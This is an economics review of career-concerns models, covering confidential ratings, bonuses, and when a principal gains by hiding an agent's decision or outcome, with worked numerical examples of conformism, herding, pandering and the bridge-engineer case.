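Colleagues can weaken each other's incentives even when they can't interfere with each other's work. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) studies agents who do separate jobs but have similar talents, perhaps because a firm hired them from the same university or trained them together. One agent's good year then suggests that the others are talented too.

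Suppose two agents' talents each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Their luck is independent, also with a variance of 1, and effort $e$ costs each agent $e^2/2$. If future employers see only an agent's own output, his effort is 0.5. If they see both outputs, they put a weight of 0.40 on his own and 0.24 on his colleague's, so his effort falls to 0.40. His colleague's output weakens his incentive, as a test score does, because it gives employers another source of information about his talent.

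The principal can do better than either with a confidential rating, a single number that she calculates from both outputs and shows only to that agent's future employers. She has to commit to the formula before the agents start work. The table gives each agent's effort under Yildirim's solution.

| Variance of luck | Effort if employers see both outputs | Effort if they see only his own | Effort under the best rating | Weight of his colleague's output in the best rating |
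|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.86 | −0.23 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.05 |

When output is a precise measure of talent, the best rating penalizes the agent for a colleague's success. Subtracting part of the colleague's output removes some of the variation that the two agents share, so the rating varies less and employers respond more strongly to each point. It also removes some information about talent. When luck matters a lot, this loss of information outweighs the stronger response, and the best rating rewards the agent for his colleague's success. If the two agents' luck is also correlated, for instance because they work under the same conditions, the best rating shifts towards penalizing a colleague's success.

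This depends on the ratings being confidential. If all employers see all the ratings, they can combine them, and Yildirim proves that the principal then gets no more effort from any agent than she would with confidential ratings. When the agents find effort equally hard, as here, the principal's best public system reveals every output, which gives the effort levels in the second column of the table. If some agents find effort much easier than others do, she may want to hide part of the information to concentrate incentives on those agents.

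The agents prefer public ratings. Their expected pay is the same under any rating system, because employers' estimates of talent are right on average, but they work less when ratings are public. Yildirim relates this to pay secrecy, since an agent's wage reveals what employers think of him. About 60% of private-sector workers in the United States reported that their employers banned or discouraged discussing pay. But employers may also want secrecy because it helps them in wage bargaining.

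Adobe, Microsoft and General Electric had moved away from ranking employees against each other by the mid-2010s, while Google, Meta and Amazon have strengthened the practice since 2022. In Yildirim's model, both groups could be right, depending on how noisy individual output is. The model leaves out that comparisons can change whom people are willing to work with. According to one account he cites, Microsoft's best developers avoided working together because strong colleagues would lower their rankings.

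### Bonuses on top of reputation

If a principal can also pay a bonus, the bonus only has to provide the incentive that reputation doesn't. Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy added bonuses to Holmström's model in 1992. They concluded that bonuses should be largest for workers close to retirement, who have little reputation left to build, and found some support for this in the pay of chief executives.

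In Holmström's model, effort adds the same amount to everyone's output, so employers learn as much about talent from a hard worker's output as from a lazy one's. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (Gan and Li, 2026) studies what happens when effort makes differences in talent more visible.

Suppose half of all workers are able. Any worker succeeds 20% of the time without effort. Effort raises that to 80% for an able worker and 40% for an ordinary one. Effort costs 0.2, workers don't know their own ability, and future employers pay each worker a wage equal to the probability that he is able.

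If these employers expect him to work, they put the chance that he is able at 67% after a success and 25% after a failure, so success raises his later pay by 0.42. A bonus of 0.08 for success brings his total reward for it to 0.5. Effort makes success 40 percentage points more likely on average, so this reward is just enough to cover the cost of effort.

But if future employers expect him to shirk, they learn nothing about his ability from a success, so a success doesn't raise his later pay. The bonus of 0.08 is then far too small to make him work, so he shirks, and the employers' expectation is correct. To guard against this, the principal could pay everyone a bonus of 0.5, which is enough even without reputation.

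Gan and Li found a cheaper way. If she gives half of the workers a bonus slightly above 0.5, they will work whatever anyone expects. Future employers know this, so they expect at least half of the workers to make an effort. Success then raises later pay by at least 0.21, and a bonus slightly above 0.29 is enough to make the other half work. The average bonus falls to about 0.40. By dividing the workers into ever smaller groups, she can reduce the average to about 0.29, with individual bonuses ranging from 0.08 to 0.50.

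This works only if future employers know the range of bonuses but not which worker got which. If they could see each worker's bonus, they could expect workers with low bonuses to shirk, and the principal would have to pay everyone 0.5 again. Gan and Li therefore argue that keeping individual contracts private can make pay less equal among workers who look the same to outside employers.

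## When is the principal better off not seeing the decision?

Holmström's manager improves his reputation by working harder. A fund manager who has already done his research can also try to improve his reputation by buying a different portfolio from the one his research supports. Prat showed that he may do this when the investor can see what he buys, and that she can then be better off not seeing his portfolio.

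### The model

In Prat's example, described earlier, the manager buys either technology shares or blue chips. The state is a technology year with probability $p$ and a blue-chip year otherwise, and the return is good if his choice matches it. An able manager's research is more accurate than an ordinary one's, but neither the manager nor the investor knows which type he is. The investor does best if the manager follows his research, since it is more often right than wrong whichever portfolio it favours.

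The manager cares only about his reputation, the investor's estimate of the probability that he is able. In an earlier version of the paper, Prat explains why the manager's payoff might equal this probability. At the end of the year a rival appears, whose chance of being able is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The investor employs whichever is more likely to be able, so a manager with a reputation of 0.6 keeps his job 60% of the time.

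The investor always sees the return, and she commits herself in advance either to seeing the portfolio as well or to not seeing it.

### Why managers imitate the smart signal

The manager's research has two possible results, and Prat calls "smart" the one that would give the investor a higher opinion of the manager if she saw it directly. In his example, half of all managers are able and half of all years are technology years. An ordinary manager's research is a coin toss in any year. An able manager's research is always right in a technology year but is also a coin toss in a blue-chip year. Prat suggests that ability might matter more for technology shares because small technology firms' prospects are harder to evaluate.

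The table shows what the research would favour for 80 typical managers.

| Manager and year | Research favours technology | Research favours blue chips |
|---|---|---|
| Able, technology year | 20 | 0 |
| Able, blue-chip year | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary, technology year | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary, blue-chip year | 10 | 10 |

Of the 50 managers whose research favours technology shares, 30 are able. Of the 30 whose research favours blue chips, 10 are able. Technology is therefore the smart signal, since it gives a manager a reputation, or probability of being able, of 3/5, compared with 1/3 for blue chips.

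Suppose the investor sees both the portfolio and the return, and expects managers to follow their research. She can work out which kind of year it was, so the manager's reputation becomes:

| Portfolio | Technology year | Blue-chip year |
|---|---|---|
| Technology shares | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Blue chips | 0 | 1/2 |

A manager whose research favours blue chips puts the probability of a technology year at only 1/3. If he buys blue chips, his expected reputation is $\tfrac13\cdot 0+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac13$. If he buys technology shares, it is $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac59$. He therefore buys technology shares, even though he expects them to do worse.

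If the investor believed that managers follow their research, every manager would buy technology shares, so she can't go on believing it. Under this conformism, she gets a good return only half the time and learns nothing about the manager, since able and ordinary managers behave the same way.

A manager who follows his research succeeds 5/8 of the time. If the principal sees only the return, his reputation is 3/5 after a good return and 1/3 after a bad one. (Prat prints the second figure as 2/5, but the two reputations, weighted by how often each return occurs, must average 1/2, the share of managers who are able.) The manager can improve his reputation only by getting a good return, so he buys whatever his research favours.

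Hiding the portfolio therefore improves both discipline and sorting. The chance of a good return this year rises from 50% to 62.5%. With the rival described above, the chance that next year's manager is able rises from 62.5% to 63.3%. If the principal also looked at the portfolio when the manager didn't expect it, that chance would be 64.6%, so she may be tempted to break her promise not to look.

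### How smart is too smart?

Seeing the portfolio does no harm if ability also matters enough in blue-chip years. Suppose an able manager's research is wrong in only a quarter of blue-chip years, instead of half. The reputations of managers who follow their research are then:

| Portfolio | Technology year | Blue-chip year |
|---|---|---|
| Technology shares | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue chips | 0 | 3/5 |

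A manager who buys blue chips in a blue-chip year now gains reputation, and one who buys technology shares in such a year loses it. If his research favours blue chips, he puts the probability of a blue-chip year at 5/7. His expected reputation is then $\tfrac57\cdot\tfrac35=\tfrac37$ if he buys blue chips and $\tfrac27\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac57\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac37$ if he buys technology shares. Because the two are equal, he is willing to follow his research, and he would strictly prefer to do so if an able manager's error rate were any lower.

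For the general condition, let $A_1$ be how much more likely an able manager's research is than an ordinary manager's to be right in a technology year, and $A_0$ the same advantage in a blue-chip year. Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the probabilities that the research of a manager of unknown ability favours technology in each kind of year. When the investor sees both the portfolio and the return, the manager is willing to follow his research if and only if

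$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{q_0}{q_1}\;\le\;\frac{A_0}{A_1}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}$$

Technology is the smart signal when $A_0/A_1$ is below $p/(1-p)$. The left-hand inequality then limits how much smarter it can be than the blue-chip signal. The right-hand inequality sets the same kind of limit when blue chips are the smart signal. In Prat's original example, $A_0/A_1$ is 0, which is below the required minimum of 2/3, so the left-hand inequality fails. With the lower error rate, the ratio and the minimum are both 1/2, so it just holds.

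Prat proved that if the condition fails, there is no equilibrium in which the manager's decision depends even partly on his research. Seeing the portfolio then makes both discipline and sorting worse. If the condition holds, discipline is the same whether or not the investor sees the portfolio, and sorting is better if she does. With the lower error rate, the chance that next year's manager is able is 64.5% if she sees only the return and 65.0% if she also sees the portfolio. This potential gain of half a percentage point is small compared with the 12.5 percentage points of good returns that she could lose to conformism in the original example.

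The odds of each state matter too. If technology years become 60% likely in the example with the lower error rate, the condition fails. Managers who followed their research would succeed 70% of the time, but when the investor can see their portfolios, they all buy the same one, which succeeds at most 60% of the time.

If research is equally accurate in both kinds of year, the condition holds whenever research is worth following. Seeing the decision is therefore harmful in this model only when some decisions give a better chance to show ability than others.

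With more than two decisions, the temptation can be even stronger. Another of Prat's examples has three portfolios. An ordinary manager's research favours the first portfolio half the time in any state, while an able manager's research favours it only when it is the best choice, and then only half the time. If managers followed their research, one who succeeded with the first portfolio would have a reputation of 1/2, lower than the 3/5 of one who failed with the second. No manager would then want to be seen buying the first portfolio, even if he were certain that it was the best.

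### Why seeing outcomes makes it safer to see decisions

Only the risk of a visible failure discourages a manager from acting as if he had received the smart signal. That risk is smaller if the investor may never find out how the manager's decision turned out.

In the original example, a manager's research may favour blue chips. The table shows such a manager's average reputation under each information regime if the investor expects him to follow his research.

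| What the investor sees | If he buys blue chips | If he buys technology shares | Gain from following his research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return only | 23/45 | 19/45 | 4/45 |
| Return and portfolio | 1/3 | 5/9 | −2/9 |
| Portfolio only | 1/3 | 3/5 | −4/15 |
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Suppose the investor sees the return with probability $u$ and the portfolio with probability $a$, independently of each other. The manager doesn't know in advance what she will see. Weighting each gain by its probability, he follows his research if

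$$\frac{4}{45}\,u(1-a)-\frac29\,ua-\frac{4}{15}\,(1-u)a\;\ge\;0$$

Multiplying by 45 and collecting terms gives

$$4u-2ua-12a\ge 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a\le\frac{2u}{6+u}$$

An investor who always sees the return can therefore look at the portfolio up to 2/7 of the time without causing conformism. She does better to look this often than never, because the manager behaves just as well and she learns more about him. If she sees the return only half the time, the limit falls to 2/13.

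| Chance of seeing the return | Highest safe chance of seeing the portfolio | The same, if able managers are wrong in only a quarter of blue-chip years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 8% | 33% |
| 50% | 15% | 60% |
| 75% | 22% | 82% |
| 100% | 29% | 100% |

Prat proved that the limit never falls as outcomes become easier to see. He compared only two cases, managers who always follow their research and managers who never do, because he couldn't rule out mixed behaviour above the limit. Mixed behaviour doesn't help in this example, because however many managers with blue-chip research already buy technology shares, the rest would gain by joining them.

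If the principal never sees the outcome, any chance that she will see the decision stops the agent from behaving honestly. Choosing the smart decision would always improve his reputation, and no outcome could later count against him. The principal is therefore better off not seeing the decision either. She then can't tell able agents from ordinary ones, but they use what they know.

Prat concludes that a principal shouldn't reveal a decision, or a plan to make one, before people can observe its results. When he wrote, more than 30 countries had open-government codes, and all of them allowed some secrecy while a decision was in progress. In Sweden, citizens could not demand information about a public decision until the government had implemented it. These rules fit Prat's conclusion, but governments also have other reasons for keeping pending decisions secret, such as protecting their position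 in negotiations.

### What if the manager knows how good he is?

Prat's manager doesn't know whether he is able, but in the earlier version of the paper, Prat works through the original example for managers who do know. Able managers follow their research even when the investor sees their portfolios. An able manager whose research favours blue chips is certain it is a blue-chip year, so he has no reason to fear a bad return. Ordinary managers, whose research is worthless, buy technology shares about 92% of the time.

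The investor no longer has a reason to avoid seeing the decision. Able managers succeed 3/4 of the time and ordinary ones half the time, so the average is still 5/8. If she sees the decision, the chance that next year's manager is able is 64.1%, compared with 63.3% if she sees only the return. But the ordinary managers' conformism does her no harm only because their research was no better than a coin toss. If their research were of some use, she would be worse off when they ignored it.

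Managers need to know a good deal about their own ability before they will use their research. Prat also considers a manager who gets only a hint about his ability. If the hint is right less than about 64% of the time, he ignores his research, just as he would with no hint.

### What if he cares about more than his average reputation?

In Prat's original example, the manager conforms as long as he values a better reputation. He doesn't have to care about his average reputation in particular, because buying technology shares gives him a better reputation than buying blue chips in a technology year and the same reputation in a blue-chip year.

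The exact payoff matters more when the condition holds only narrowly. With the lower error rate, a manager whose research favours blue chips is indifferent between the portfolios if he cares about his average reputation. Following his research leaves him with a reputation of 3/5 or 0, and going against it leaves him with 2/3 or 1/3. If the employer keeps only managers with a reputation of at least 1/2, the manager strictly prefers to follow his research, because this gives him a 5/7 chance of keeping his job instead of 2/7. If the employer dismisses only managers whose reputation falls below 1/4, the manager conforms, because buying technology shares guarantees that he keeps his job.

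Prat found that whenever the agent's payoff rises with reputation, a greater chance of the principal seeing the decision never makes honest behaviour easier to sustain. When the payoff isn't proportional to reputation, he couldn't prove that a greater chance of seeing the outcome always makes honest behaviour easier to sustain.

The manager might also care about the return itself. In the original example, following blue-chip research raises the chance of a good return by 1/3 but lowers his average reputation by 2/9 if the investor sees the portfolio. He would therefore follow it only if he valued a good return at least 2/3 as much as a rise in reputation from 0 to 1, so a small bonus or a mild sense of duty wouldn't be enough.

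### Which equilibrium?

The model has several equilibria, and Prat compares the best one for the investor under each information regime. Hiding the portfolio makes honest behaviour possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the investor expects every manager to buy the same portfolio regardless of his research, she won't treat the return as evidence of ability, and no manager will have a reason to improve the return. In another equilibrium, managers buy the opposite of what their research favours, and the investor takes a bad return as a sign of ability.

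These possibilities seem less worrying when the portfolio is hidden. A manager whose return doesn't affect his reputation is indifferent between the portfolios, so even a slight wish to serve the investor leads him to follow his research. When the investor can see the portfolio, the same slight wish isn't enough to make honest behaviour an equilibrium in the original example.

When managers do conform, they could all buy blue chips instead of technology shares if the investor would think badly of anyone who didn't. If the two states are equally likely, she does equally badly either way. If one state is more likely, she does better when they all buy the portfolio that suits it.

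### Copying other managers

Prat's manager has nobody to copy, but a manager who can see what others have bought may imitate them, which economists call herding. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations may copy each other's investments and ignore substantial private information.

In their account, copying improves a manager's reputation because able managers tend to receive similar information. For example, suppose each year has a 45% chance of being a technology year, and half of all managers are able. An able manager's research is right three times in four, whether or not it is a technology year. An ordinary manager's research is right half the time. Two able managers always get the same result, but if either is ordinary, their results are independent.

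The first manager's research favours technology shares, and he buys them. The second manager sees this, but his own research favours blue chips. The two results cancel out, so he still thinks a technology year has a probability of 45%. If the investor expects him to follow his research, his reputation will be:

| Second manager's portfolio | Technology year | Blue-chip year |
|---|---|---|
| Technology shares, like the first manager | 9/14 | 1/2 |
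| Blue chips | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If both managers buy technology shares and do badly, the second manager's reputation is 1/2, which is no worse than if he had been right on his own. If he is wrong on his own, it falls to 1/6. Copying gives him an average reputation of 0.56, and following his research gives him 0.35. He therefore copies, which lowers his investor's chance of a good return from 55% to 45%.

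Scharfstein and Stein argued that this happens only if able managers' information is correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment* (2000) showed that, except in degenerate cases, herding in the same model doesn't require correlation. In the example, suppose that all research is independent and that technology years have a probability of 55%. The second manager again copies the first, because the two research results cancel out and technology shares are still the better bet. This time copying doesn't harm his own investor, but it does harm later managers, who can't learn anything about his research from what he bought.

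Letting experts give advice instead of buying and selling doesn't solve the problem. *Professional Advice* (2006), also by Ottaviani and Sørensen, studies experts who can describe their information in as much detail as they like. When they care about appearing well informed, they effectively use at most two messages. When they speak one after another, they eventually herd, even if their information is independent, and their listeners never learn everything the experts know.

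A principal may want to hide an agent's decision from other agents even if seeing it herself would do no harm. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) describes markets in which fund managers with good reputations pay for information while those with poor reputations copy others. More frequent disclosure of portfolios may protect investors, but it can also make copying easier.

### When experts play safe

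Conformism can mean taking risks. In Prat's example, managers rush into technology shares because ability shows there. Wanting a good reputation can make experts bold or cautious, depending on how observers judge someone who avoids risk.

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, consider an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky project. They assume that safe advice leaves his reputation unchanged. If the principal carries out a risky project, success raises his payoff from reputation by $G$ and failure lowers it by $L$. She may also pay him a bonus worth $b$ for a success. He recommends the project if its chance of success is at least

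$$\bar p=\frac{L}{G+b+L}$$

For example, if an expert gains 0.1 from a success, loses 0.2 from a failure and receives no bonus, he needs a 2/3 chance of success. An expert with a better reputation might gain only 0.05 from a success and still lose 0.2 from a failure, so he would need a 4/5 chance. A bonus of 0.1 for success would lower the first expert's requirement to 1/2.

Lukyanov and Vlasova find that experts with better reputations are more cautious if the harm from failure, relative to the benefit of success, increases with reputation. If the relative benefit of success increases instead, the best-regarded experts may take more risks. The principal can also make the expert's reputation matter less often by carrying out fewer of his risky recommendations, but this doesn't change what he recommends, because it reduces the chance that success will affect him and the chance that failure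 will by the same proportion.

The assumption that safe advice doesn't affect reputation removes the source of Prat's conformism, since the expert's choice is not itself a sign of ability. But if able and ordinary experts recommend risky projects equally often, an expert who is only just willing to recommend one is less likely to succeed than most of those who do, so he loses reputation on average by recommending it. If he cares only about his average reputation, he should choose the safe option. The least confident of the remaining experts should then do the same, and so on. Risky advice could disappear altogether unless a bonus or another benefit makes up for the loss.

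*Endogenous Vindication* (2025), by the same two economists, studies a related case, in which a client needs an expert's certificate before starting a project. If the expert withholds it, his reputation stays the same, but if he releases it and the project goes ahead, the result changes his reputation and his future wages. An expert who doesn't mind risk releases every certificate that would benefit the client, because his reputation stays the same on average. One who dislikes risk may withhold such a certificate to keep his income steady.

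Making the project easier for the client can do harm. Suppose a favourable assessment is right 90% of the time if the expert is able and 60% if he is ordinary, and his reputation starts at 1/2. If the client's effort gives a sound project a 40% chance of success, failure lowers the expert's reputation to 0.46. If the project becomes easier and the client works hard enough to raise that chance to 80%, failure lowers it to 0.35, because the failure is harder to blame on the client. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that this can make the expert withhold certificates he would have released when the project was harder.

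### When the decision has to be public

A principal can't always hide the decision. For example, a committee that advises on new drugs may have to publish how each member voted. But the principal can still choose what else the public learns about the experts.

*Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) studies a panel whose members each lean towards one conclusion, perhaps because a drug's maker has paid them for other work. Members lose something personally if they go against their leaning. Every member's report is public, and the public later learns the truth. An auditor knows which way each member leans. She can publish each member's leaning by name, publish only how many members lean each way, or publish nothing about their leanings. She publishes after the members report, under a rule they know beforehand.

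Publishing the list of names weakens an expert's incentive to follow the evidence. If he reports what his leaning would suggest and turns out to be wrong, the public partly excuses him, because it learns less about his ability from that report. Publishing nothing, or only the numbers, removes this excuse. With only the numbers, an unexpected report also changes the public's guess about how everyone on the panel leans. In a large panel where hardly anyone goes against his leaning, the gain in reputation from doing so is four times as large with no disclosure as with the list, and five times as large with only the numbers as with the list.

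For a given set of reports, the numbers are as useful as the list for working out the truth, but the list adds information about whom to excuse. These results hold only if outsiders can't guess each expert's leaning from his known affiliations. Publishing the numbers also doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which every expert follows his leaning.

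## Is it always good for the principal to see the outcome?

In Prat's model, seeing outcomes makes it safer for the principal to see decisions. But many principals have to judge the agent before the outcome appears. A governor may face an election two years after a tax reform whose effects take five years to appear, so voters can judge him only by his decision.

### Choosing the popular policy

Political economists call it pandering when an official chooses a policy because it is popular, even though he knows another would be better for the public. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole study an official who knows which of two policies is better for voters. Voters know only which policy is more likely to be better, and they favor that one. Some officials want what is best for voters, while others always want the opposite. Both kinds also like being in office.

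For example, suppose a governor can cut a tax or keep it, and voters think there is a 60% chance that a cut is right. Seventy percent of governors are loyal, meaning they share the voters' aims. Winning another term is worth twice as much to a governor as getting his way on the tax.

If every governor did what he preferred, 78% of those who cut the tax would be loyal, compared with 61% of those who kept it. Voters would therefore re-elect only governors who cut it. Because governors care more about staying in office than about the tax, they all cut it, and voters learn nothing about who is loyal. The decision is right 60% of the time, whereas an official whom voters couldn't remove would follow his own preference and be right 70% of the time.

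Now suppose voters have a chance $q$ of learning before the election whether the decision was right, and that they re-elect a governor they know was right and remove one they know was wrong. A loyal governor who knows that the cut is wrong can cut the tax and hope that voters don't find out, which is worth $2(1-q)$ to him. Keeping the tax is worth $1+2q$, because he gets his way and also wins another term if voters find out. He therefore keeps the tax if $q$ exceeds 1/4. Disloyal governors have to give up what they want to do the right thing, so they do it reliably only if $q$ is above 1/2.

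| Chance that voters learn the outcome in time | What governors do | Right this term | Right next term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All choose the popular policy | 60% | 70% |
| 40% | Loyal governors do what is right, and disloyal ones sometimes do | 76% | 77% |
| 60% | All do what is right | 100% | 70% |

In the middle row, a disloyal governor does the right thing a third of the time when the popular policy is right, and never when the popular policy is wrong. Voters get better decisions now and can remove some of the disloyal governors. In the last row, discipline is perfect, but there is no sorting because loyal and disloyal governors behave identically. Maskin and Tirole call this forward-looking pandering, because governors try to please voters on election day, when voters may know more than they do now.

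The model therefore supports giving voters better information about outcomes. Maskin and Tirole mention independent evaluators such as the US General Accounting Office, and suggest that these are usually unelected because an elected evaluator might pander too. Faster feedback could also attract more loyal candidates, because it makes office more rewarding for them and less rewarding for others. Pandering is less of a problem for very important decisions, such as whether to go to war, if the official cares more about getting them right than about staying in office.

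### Looking able or looking loyal

An official may also pander to look able, as in a model that Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published in 2001. As Maskin and Tirole describe it, able officials have better information than others, and an official wants voters to think he is able.

Suppose the popular policy again has a 60% chance of being right. Half of officials are able and always know which policy is right. The other half are ordinary, and their information is right 70% of the time. Each official knows which kind he is, and he keeps his job with a probability equal to his reputation. If all officials follow their information, able ones choose the popular policy 60% of the time and ordinary ones 54% of the time. An official who chooses the popular policy therefore has a reputation of 0.53, compared with 0.47 for one who chooses the unpopular policy.

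A 2011 article from Stanford's Graduate School of Business calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof". An official who chooses the unpopular policy needs voters to see that he was right. If they learn that he was right, his reputation is 0.59 whichever policy he chose, and if they learn that he was wrong, it is zero. An ordinary official whose information favours the unpopular policy is only 61% sure that it is right, so he follows his information only if voters have at least a 32% chance of learning the outcome in time. An able official is certain of his information and needs only a 9% chance.

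Pandering wastes information, but when officials want to look loyal rather than able, it can also make disloyal officials do what voters want.

An official may also avoid a decision because of the kind of person who usually makes it. In *Government transparency and policymaking*, Fox (2007) studies a lawmaker whose voters worry that he is an ideologue. When he expects his choices to be widely publicized, he may pick a policy that makes him look unbiased over the one he knows is best. For instance, a lawmaker whom voters suspect of always siding with business might vote for a regulation he knows will do harm.

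### A rare danger

In all of these models, an agent who expects the principal to see the outcome has more reason to try to be right. In *Costly transparency*, Fox and Van Weelden (2012) showed that this can hurt the principal when one kind of error is worse for her than the other.

Suppose 10% of a city's bridges have a dangerous fault. An engineer tests each bridge and decides whether to close it, and his test is right 80% of the time. Leaving a faulty bridge open costs the city 10 on average, and closing a sound one costs 1.

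The test gives a warning for 8% of bridges because they are faulty and for another 18% by mistake. A warning is therefore right only 31% of the time. An engineer who wants to be right as often as possible ignores every warning and is right about 90% of bridges. The city's average loss is then $0.1 \times 10 = 1.0$. If he acted on every warning, he would be right only 80% of the time, but the loss would fall to

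$$0.02\times 10+0.18\times 1=0.38$$

The city wants the engineer to close a bridge whenever the chance of a fault is above 1/11, because an open faulty bridge costs ten times as much as a closed sound one. He closes it only if the chance is above 1/2. In Prat's model, the two cutoffs are the same because every wrong decision costs the investor the same amount, so a manager who tries to be right also serves her best.

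An expert who follows his information may also hurt the principal if she would be better off with the opposite decision. This is how Garcia-Martinez (2013), in *The Perverse Incentive of Knowing the Truth*, explains Fox and Van Weelden's result. If an open faulty bridge cost 50, the city would want to close even bridges that passed the test, since 2.7% of those are faulty, but an engineer who wants to be right would leave them open.

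### Why seeing both can be worse than seeing either

Fox and Van Weelden's expert is career-minded, so his choices depend on what the principal sees. Suppose a quarter of engineers are able and never make a mistake, while the rest use the test that is right 80% of the time. Each engineer knows which kind he is and wants the city to think he is able.

If the city sees only which bridges an engineer closes, ordinary engineers have to close as many as able ones would, which is 10%. If they closed fewer, closing a bridge would be a sign of ability, and they would start to close more. They get warnings for 26% of bridges, so they act on 38% of their warnings.

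If the city learns only whether the engineer was right, he ignores all warnings, as before. If it also sees his decision, he acts on 29% of warnings. A correct closure then gives him a reputation of 0.59, while correctly leaving a bridge open gives him only 0.26, because ordinary engineers often do that too. The higher reputation makes up for the greater risk of being wrong when he closes a bridge.

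The table shows the average loss per bridge from an ordinary engineer.

| What the city sees | Share of warnings he acts on | Loss if a missed fault costs 10 | Loss if it costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 38% | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Decision and outcome | 29% | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Outcome only | 0% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

When a missed fault costs 10, the city wants the engineer to act on more warnings, so it does best to see only his decisions. When it costs 1, he should ignore them all, so the city does best to see only whether he was right. If it sees both, his behaviour is in between, which is never the best of the three. Fox and Van Weelden proved that whenever one state is sufficiently likely from the start, the principal should see only the decision or only the outcome. In the example, the result depends on faults being rare. If half of all bridges were faulty, a warning would be right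 80% of the time, and an engineer judged by outcomes alone would act on it.

If the city sees only the decision, however, the engineer's reputation depends on how many bridges he closes, not on which ones. The loss in the table therefore depends on his choosing from the bridges with warnings, which he might do if he cares slightly about safety. If he closed bridges at random, the loss would be 0.99. The city would also learn nothing about his ability, so it couldn't use his record to decide whether to keep him. The table measures only the quality of his current decisions, and a city that expects to hire many more engineers might accept worse decisions now to find out who is able.

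### When seeing the outcome makes the agent less honest

Garcia-Martinez found a case in which an expert acts against his information if the principal sees the outcome, even though both errors are equally harmful. The principal sees the decision either way. The expert wants to look well informed, but he also wants to show that he isn't biased.

Suppose an expert decides whether to regulate a financial market, and each option is equally likely to be right. Of all experts, 20% are perfectly informed and always honest, and 6% are so opposed to regulation that they never choose it. The remaining 74% are typical experts whose information is right 60% of the time. A typical expert's payoff is the principal's estimate of the chance that he is perfectly informed, plus her estimate of the chance that he is unbiased.

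A typical expert whose information favours regulation always chooses it. The difficulty comes when his information is against regulation, because a biased expert would also choose not to regulate.

If the principal has almost no chance of learning the outcome, the agent follows such information 34% of the time. She then believes that an agent who decides against regulation has a 35% chance of being perfectly informed and a 21% chance of being biased. If he chooses regulation, she puts these chances at 14% and zero. The agent finds these two reputations equally attractive.

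If she is certain to learn the outcome, he never follows it. Suppose she expected him to follow it 34% of the time, as before. If he decided against regulation and was wrong, she would know that he wasn't perfectly informed, and her estimate of the chance that he was biased would rise to 37%. If he wrongly chose regulation, she would know that he was ordinary but not biased. Since he has a 40% chance of being wrong, he prefers to risk the mistake that would show he isn't biased. He now chooses regulation every time and is right half the time, compared with 53% when she hardly ever learns the outcome.

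This happens only under narrow conditions. The expert's information has to be fairly poor, since a better-informed expert would have less to fear from the outcome. Biased experts also have to be common enough to worry him, but not so common that he would always avoid their choice anyway.

### Voters who see only how they have fared

Voters often know how their own lives have gone but not what their representative did. In *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014) asked whether voters would be better off if they also saw their representative's policy. In this report's terms, voters see a noisy outcome and may or may not see the decision.

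In their model, policies lie along a line from left to right, with the voter's ideal at 0. A moderate politician always chooses 0, while an extremist on the right prefers a positive number. The voter's welfare is a random amount minus the square of the policy. After one term, the voter either re-elects the politician or replaces him with a challenger from the left, who may also be extreme.

If the voter sees the policy, any policy other than 0 shows that the politician is an extremist, and he loses. He therefore chooses either 0, as a moderate would, or his own ideal policy. If the voter sees only her welfare, moving a little towards the centre makes him a little more likely to win, so he compromises.

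For example, suppose half of all politicians are moderates, right-wing extremists want 0.8, left-wing extremists want −0.8, and luck has a variance of 1. Voters and politicians give the next term a weight of either 0.2 or 0.3 and give the remaining weight to this term. The results below come from the model's formulas.

| Weight on the next term | What the voter sees | Extremist's policy | Chance that an extremist loses | Voter's average loss |
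|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Welfare only | 0.69 | 59% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | Welfare and policy | 0.80 | 100% | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | Welfare only | 0.63 | 58% | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | Welfare and policy | 0 | 0% | 0.10 |

With a weight of 0.2, the extremist won't completely sacrifice what he wants in order to win. If the voter sees his policy, she always removes him, but she gets his extreme policy first. She is better off not seeing it. With a weight of 0.3, he imitates a moderate when she sees his policy. This leaves her unable to remove him, but it helps her now, and overall she does much better than if she didn't see the policy. Even when extremists imitate moderates, some voters would be better off not seeing the policy, because they would then have a chance of removing extremists before the next term.

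Unlike in the pandering models, a politician never improves his chances of re-election by choosing a worse policy. Extra information hurts the voter because it changes how far he moderates and how easily she can tell what type of politician he is. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita also study politicians who supply effort. If effort is at least as productive for able politicians as for ordinary ones, the voter is better off not seeing their effort because, like Holmström's manager, they work harder when it is hidden. If effort is less productive for able politicians, they still work harder when it is hidden, but the voter becomes worse at picking able ones.

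They argue that surveys of how much voters know can't show by themselves how well a democracy works, because politicians also respond to what voters know. They do not conclude that voters should know less.

### Paying for false alarms

A principal who can write a contract has another way to deal with unequal costs. Suppose again that outsiders learn only whether the engineer was right about a bridge, but the city can also tell a false alarm from a missed fault. The city could then pay him each time he closes a bridge that turns out to be sound.

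One unit of pay is worth as much to him as raising his reputation from 0 to 1. If everyone expects him to act on warnings, ignoring one improves his expected reputation by 0.11. He expects to collect the payment on 69% of the warnings he acts on, so a payment of about 0.16 is enough to make him act on a warning. It isn't enough to make him close bridges that passed the test.

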